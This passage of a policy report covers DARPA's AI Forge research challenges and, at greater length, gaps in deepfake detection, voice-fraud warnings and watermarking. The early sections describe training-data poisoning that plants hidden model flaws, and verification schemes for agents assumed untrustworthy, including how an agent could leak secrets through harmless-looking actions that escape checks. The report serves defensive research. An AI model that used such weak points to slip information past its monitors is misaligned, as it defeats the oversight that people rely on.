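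Control of autonomous research is the clearest addition and now has its own heading. The first report covered it in a few lines on the need for sandboxes that stop a rogue "AI scientist" from doing physical or digital harm.

The robustness challenges also emphasize recovery more. In June DARPA wanted models that could withstand poisoned training data, meaning files an attacker has planted to give the model a hidden flaw. It warned that a small, constant number of files could be enough. If that number were 300, the files would make up 0.03% of a collection of a million files and 0.00003% of a billion, so a larger collection would make them harder to find without weakening the attack. The second list has no separate heading for training data, but one challenge covers keeping AI secure and available after a compromise, whatever its cause.

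Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, also no longer has its own heading. In the first report, DARPA took the position that its benefits outweigh its risks. Researchers could propose ways to make continual learning safer, but a team that wanted to test whether the military should use it at all would have had to challenge the requirement.

Some of the missing subjects may fit under the broader new headings. But rejected teams can reapply only if their ideas match the current list, so a group that spent the summer on data poisoning may have to rewrite its proposal. Neither list includes a challenge on detecting deepfakes.

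### From secret files to a research question

The second list's "Enforce Authorized Bounds" seems to continue the first list's challenge on sandboxes, which are restricted environments that limit what software can reach. In one of the mission problems behind the sandbox challenge, an intelligence agency wants an AI agent to work with both secret and unclassified files. While writing an unclassified briefing, the agent might include a detail from a secret report without anyone intending it.

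DARPA turned problems of this kind into a research question in roughly three moves:

1. It described the problem in general terms, as setting limits on an agent's actions, permissions and flow of information that someone can verify. A university team can study this with invented files and no security clearance.
2. It told researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy. An instruction to keep secrets is then not enough, and the surrounding system has to enforce the limit.
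3. It identified the main obstacle, which is that checking every action in advance can make the agent too slow to be useful. So researchers have to work out which checks can wait.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each check takes two seconds. Checking every action in advance would add more than five and a half hours of waiting a day. If only the 200 riskiest actions need approval, the wait is under seven minutes. The system could check a random 1% of the other 9,800 actions afterward. If one in 100 of those 9,800 breaks a rule, each day's sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one violation.

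The weak point is the choice of the 200, because an agent might reveal a secret through something that looks harmless, such as a file name, and a later check cannot undo the leak. DARPA suggests exploring this approach, called risk-tiered verification, along with statistical audits and monitoring that runs alongside the agent.

The restated question doesn't specify how much delay or how many leaks the agency would accept. Unlike SemaFor's teams, AI Forge teams have to propose their own measures, so a sandbox could impress the council and still be too slow or leak too much for the agency that needed it. DARPA does not identify the agency that raised the problem, so a team may not know whom to ask.

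### What the AI companies do

The companies' clearest role so far has been to help choose the problems. DARPA said eight companies took part in the workshop but did not name them in its report. GovSignals' list of participants in August included government sponsors and universities but no companies.

DARPA hopes for much more, and on its program page, also titled *AI Forge*, it tells the companies that the forum can "expand national security credibility" for them and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. It calls the research pre-competitive, meaning that rivals can share the results before each builds its own products. Representatives of companies that join may read and review what the universities submitted in June. They can also work on projects as subcontractors if Riverside Research approves.

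Involving these companies makes sense because they know which problems are hard and own the models that matter most. But the Center, one of the forum's founders, tests the companies' models, and verification methods from AI Forge could be used in those tests. A company that helps choose the research has some influence over how the government will later judge its products. The open licenses reduce this risk because outsiders can inspect the methods.

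Access to models may matter more than influence. DARPA promises universities models and computing power on the scale that the leading companies use, but the first cycle offered them through cloud services and credits. Credits usually let a team query a model and study its answers. The first interpretability challenge required teams to find which internal mechanism caused a decision, and for that they need the model's weights. They could use a model with public weights, but a method that works there may not work on a company's most capable system. Credits are well suited to another challenge on the first list, which was for researchers without access to a model's internals.

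### What fits into 12 months

In a year, a team with a working method can apply it to a new problem, build a benchmark or turn a laboratory technique into a prototype. Griffin takes the short duration as a sign that DARPA wants focused work that produces a deliverable. A sandbox for agents suits this format because the team can demonstrate it to the council and publish the code.

A one-year project is poorly suited to developing a new theory of why models behave as they do, or to any work that depends on hiring. A doctoral student takes several years to train, and a postdoc recruited after the award may arrive halfway through the year. DARPA knows that universities can be slow, and in June it asked them whether they had ever completed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. The lead researcher must give the project at least 20% of their time, about one day a week, so people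 already in the laboratory will do most of the work.

Failures over time are hard to study because a team investigating whether trust in a system remains justified as conditions change can observe at most a year of change. DARPA will probably revise its list of problems twice in that time.

The published cycle ends with the demonstration and has no step for handing the result to an agency or paying for upkeep. DARPA hopes a successful project will persuade AI companies to invest in the subject themselves. That could work for a tool that also protects commercial agents. It is less likely to work for a tool that only an intelligence agency needs, which is the kind of need DARPA created the program to meet.

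### Results and reactions so far

The forum's site listed no active projects or published results in late August, and DARPA's program page listed no winners in late October. On November 25 the home page still gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule. If the first projects start in January 2027, the teams will demonstrate their results around the end of that year, nearly two and a half years after the Action Plan.

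DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Griffin's guess of 20 to 60 projects running at once seems too high, and Griffin notes that DARPA had not disclosed a budget. Even ten projects at the first cycle's funding cap would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing. If all 129 institutions applied for those ten, about one in 13 would win.

There has been little public criticism of AI Forge. Griffin advises universities to consider whether they want a lasting relationship with defense and intelligence agencies and the open-source terms that come with it. This is more a caution to applicants than an objection to the program. Some people in AI safety have welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers write, reprints Marge's letter to universities and calls the project a crucial step toward getting alignment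 research into government and military use.

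## Needs the calls did not cover

DARPA drew the problems for AI Forge from a workshop with AI companies and defense officials. Journalists in poorer countries, victims of sexual deepfakes and people who get phone calls from cloned voices rarely had a similar chance to shape the calls for deepfake research. Evidence of their needs comes from tests on fakes that circulated online, a human rights group's casework, and a count of what researchers have studied.

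### Languages and poor recordings

One of these needs was better access to deepfake detection tools for journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Nine experts who advised on a Facebook-funded contest to build deepfake detectors had pointed it out by 2020, according to *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021). Later tests suggest that access alone would not have been enough.

TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit, ran a free service where journalists, and later anyone, could check a suspicious file. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from files that people flagged there or on social media in 2024. The test has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Camp.org, a private donor, paid for the work.

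Open-source detectors did far worse on these files than on the collections their developers had used. Chandra and colleagues report that the average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores they list give a fall of about 41%. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so falls of this size leave a detector close to guessing. The best of the nine detectors scored 0.63.

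The best commercial detectors classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would classify at least 90% correctly. The test is probably harder than everyday material, because people often submitted files they couldn't judge themselves. The commercial audio score may be too high, since the team used commercial detectors to help label some recordings.

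The team then retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the files. The audio detectors improved most, but their accuracy was still 7% lower on other languages than on English, and 18% lower with background music, which a forger can easily add. The 7% figure is an average across 51 languages. About 79% of the material is in English, so each of the others makes up 0.4% on average, too little to show how well a detector handles any one of them.

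Since 2023, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, run by the human rights group WITNESS, has passed suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, an article by the group's researcher shirin anlen (2025), describes several cases. In Cambodia, some tools didn't support Khmer, so they couldn't analyze a recording that seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination. In Sudan, tools failed on a walkie-talkie message because their training data contained no such audio. In Mexico, public detectors contradicted each other about a picture of the president with a drug lord.

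From these cases and from interviews, anlen and Wojciak, in *TRIED*, derive six criteria for a useful detector:

1. It works on noisy and compressed files.
2. It explains its results and its limits.
3. Its intended users can afford it and run it without special skills or a fast connection.
4. It works equally well across languages and skin tones.
5. Its developers keep it up to date, and withdraw it when they stop.
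6. It fits in with other checks, such as satellite images and witness accounts.

These criteria set no passing scores, so two buyers could reach different conclusions about the same tool. WITNESS also receives these cases because they are difficult, so they show how tools fail but not how often. In a submission to NIST, WITNESS (2025) asked for tests of this kind to be included in standards for detection tools.

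The language gap comes mostly from the agencies' choices. They fund tools for users at home, so none of the tools are intended for someone like a Cambodian journalist. SemaFor concentrated on English, while VIGILANT covered Estonian and Greek because police from those countries were partners. TRADEF showed that a modest grant can fund a collection in Arabic dialects. The walkie-talkie case is more of a technical problem, because developers can't train for every kind of recording. A funder could still require a tool to warn users when a file is unlike anything in its training data.

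### Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) sorted 438 research papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they address. Of the 389 that address a specific threat, 276 (71%) concern videos of public figures and 111 concern audio. One concerns sexual deepfakes that people make of classmates, colleagues or acquaintances. None concerns detecting a fake during a live call.

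Raza compares this with reports of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in 2024, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors.

The comparison is rough, since papers and videos have no common scale and the charity may have found more videos partly because it received more reports. Raza's sample also includes little from conferences on security and on how people use computers, where some of the work on victims appears. But one paper in 389 is too few for the sampling to explain the whole gap.

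Victims of sexual deepfakes usually know that the picture is fake, so a detector adds little. They need someone to find the copies and take them down. StopNCII.org turns a person's image into a digital fingerprint, which platforms can match against uploads. Raza would add software that can sort through many images using only a few genuine photographs of the victim. It should run on the victim's phone, so that no intimate picture has to leave it.

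The law explains part of this gap. Researchers can't collect AI-generated child abuse images, and they can't share intimate pictures the way they share face-swap videos. Raza suggests sending the detector to a platform that holds the images, so that only the scores come back, or making a first test set with consenting adults. Both options need partners, so the funding rules matter. The EU's 2021 topic required projects to include police forces, but none of the American, French, German, British or EU calls for deepfake tools required a victims' service. The closest public work, such as the British test set for detectors of child abuse images, was meant for the police.

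Voice fraud poses a different problem because a warning is useful only during the call. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Other criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. To warn the victim before the call ends, software has to judge sound a few seconds at a time, over a phone line that distorts the traces of fake audio that detectors rely on.

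Frequent checks also lead to more false alarms. Suppose the software checks a five-minute call every five seconds and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, 45% of genuine calls will produce at least one false warning, and people will soon ignore the warnings.

Technical difficulty therefore explains much of this gap, but the agencies did little to push researchers to close it. SemaFor set no targets for speed. The French contest on generated speech came closest to addressing it, but its entrants analyzed recordings that the defense ministry sent them. Raza asks funders to base their funding calls on the harms recorded since 2022, which would at least lead them to cover live calls.

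### Who keeps a detector current

Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, measured how quickly a detector's performance declines. Their detector, built at the Alan Turing Institute, reached an AUC above 0.998 on deepfakes of the time. On fakes made with techniques from six months later, the share it caught fell by more than 30%, so a detector that had caught 95 of 100 fakes would then catch about 65. The decline is not always so steep. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that the leading teams in the SAFE contest did fairly well on fakes from unfamiliar generators.

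SemaFor's tools show what can happen after several years. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested three of them on political images and videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. The set is small, with 232 images and 173 videos, and includes genuine items that people had called fake. These are the ranges of AUC:

| Detectors | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
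| 3 from SemaFor | 0.30–0.57 | 0.51–0.66 |
| 12 from universities | 0.49–0.75 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Commercial (9 for images, 3 for videos) | 0.39–0.96 | 0.45–0.78 |

Two of the three SemaFor detectors scored below 0.5 on images, meaning they tended to rate genuine images as more suspicious than fakes. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tools may not have been updated since the program ended, and that their developers trained them on too few generators. The test can't show how much each factor contributed. Some of the tools were also built to detect one kind of fake, not the mixture tested here. Four of the commercial tools scored above 0.94 on images, but others did no better than guessing, so a paid detector isn't necessarily accurate.

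Deepfake detectors kept current by ordinary methods need "frequent and expensive retraining", according to *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025), which proposes a cheaper way to train them to recognize new deepfake techniques without forgetting old ones. Companies can pay for retraining from sales, but a university team or police laboratory needs another grant.

It may be cheaper for an agency to pay for a steady supply of new, labeled fakes, which could help many developers at once. After retraining, the best open-source detectors in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 test came close to the commercial ones for audio and video. Based on this, Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' main advantage is their data.

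Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS already maintain a similar collection for testing. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) describes more than 50,000 items, with a few samples from each of many generators. The partners add samples from new generators as they come out, and Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026. However, the terms forbid using the collection for training.

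Detectors become less accurate over time for technical reasons, but they go unrepaired because of how agencies fund them. Under WITNESS's fifth criterion, DARPA should update the tools in SemaFor's catalog or take them down. At a minimum, it could add a warning about their age, which would take very little work.

### A half-hour course for analysts

An agency can also train the people who look at the images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe a 30-minute course for 32 US intelligence analysts. The experiment worked like this:

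1. The researchers divided 97 images, 47 genuine and 50 AI-generated, into sets A and B.
2. One group of analysts judged 40 images from set A, took the course, and then judged 40 from set B. The other group did the reverse.
3. In the course, an expert showed 50 AI-generated and seven genuine images and pointed out signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled text and impossible shadows.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, and that analysts improved mainly at recognizing genuine photographs. The averages in their own results support a smaller gain:

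| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

On the same images, analysts who had taken the course scored about 5.5 points higher than those who had not. The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' improvements, as one group went from 68% to 78% and the other from 72% to 73%. That difference mostly reflects the images, because the first group moved from the harder set to the easier one and the second moved the opposite way. Comparing scores on the same images gives a gain of about 8 points on fakes and 3 on genuine photographs, the reverse of the reported pattern.

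The course probably helped, because a separate analysis that averages over both groups also finds that analysts became better at telling genuine photographs from fakes. But after the course they still mistook about a third of the genuine photographs for fakes. Nobody tested them again weeks later, so the study can't show whether the skill lasts. The images were stills from 2024 generators, so it also can't show whether the skill works on newer fakes, audio or video, and advice about malformed hands goes out of date.

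Half an hour of training for an analyst costs little compared with a detector program. The Defense Department helped fund the study and one of its authors works at the National Security Agency, so this need did attract public money. Analysts without forensic experience gained about 9 points and those with more than a year of it gained about 2, so the course would probably help newcomers most.

### Provenance and watermarks

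Provenance and watermarking start when someone makes a file, whereas detection starts once a fake exists. A provenance record is signed information about a file's origin and edits. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a watermark as a pair of programs, one that embeds a signal and one that detects it. In some schemes both programs use the same secret key. Anyone who learned the key could forge or remove the mark, so the company has to keep the key private, and outsiders can check a file only with the company's help. Other schemes have a public key that lets anyone check for the mark.

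Governments mostly wrote rules and left the technology to companies. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to label AI-generated content. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking research, notes that it is important for such laws to match what watermarks can do. Public research funding has been small. SPRIND paid the DeepShield team to develop its watermarks, and South Korea's science ministry supported one of the researchers who wrote *AI Watermarking* (2026), which compares the policies with the technology.

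Companies can therefore decide how much anyone learns about their watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that companies claim to comply with the rules while hiding the technical details, and calls for standards and independent tests. A standards agency could provide both without inventing anything. NIST's 2024 guide did not provide them, and the US government has since dropped such standards from the Center's tasks, so the gap is largely the government's choice.

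Watermarks and signatures also have serious technical limits. Compressing, resizing or cropping a picture can remove a watermark by accident, and some theoretical results suggest that no watermark can survive every attack. A forger can also use a generator that doesn't add one. Raza points out that neither method helps a parent who hears a cloned voice on the phone, because a live call carries no signature to check.

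### What agencies can leave to others

An agency could fairly reply that much of this is not its job. DARPA works for national security, and a research agency can't run a helpline or order a platform to delete a picture. Raza considers the stronger argument that scams succeed through social pressure and sexual deepfakes spread through platforms and schools, so regulators, teachers and the police should provide the remedies. Raza replies that AI has greatly increased the scale of both. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that a detector is the best remedy. For example, a company can require staff to call back on a known number before any large transfer, which works however good the fake is.

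Agencies can also defend their focus on public figures as preparation for rare events that could do great damage. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024, but accepts that 2028 may be different.

The reply is weaker for needs that no company or regulator has a reason to meet. Insurers and banks will pay for detectors that protect their own money, but few customers will pay for one that works in Khmer. Agencies could add more languages to the tests they already fund, or pay local journalists to collect examples, without running a service themselves.
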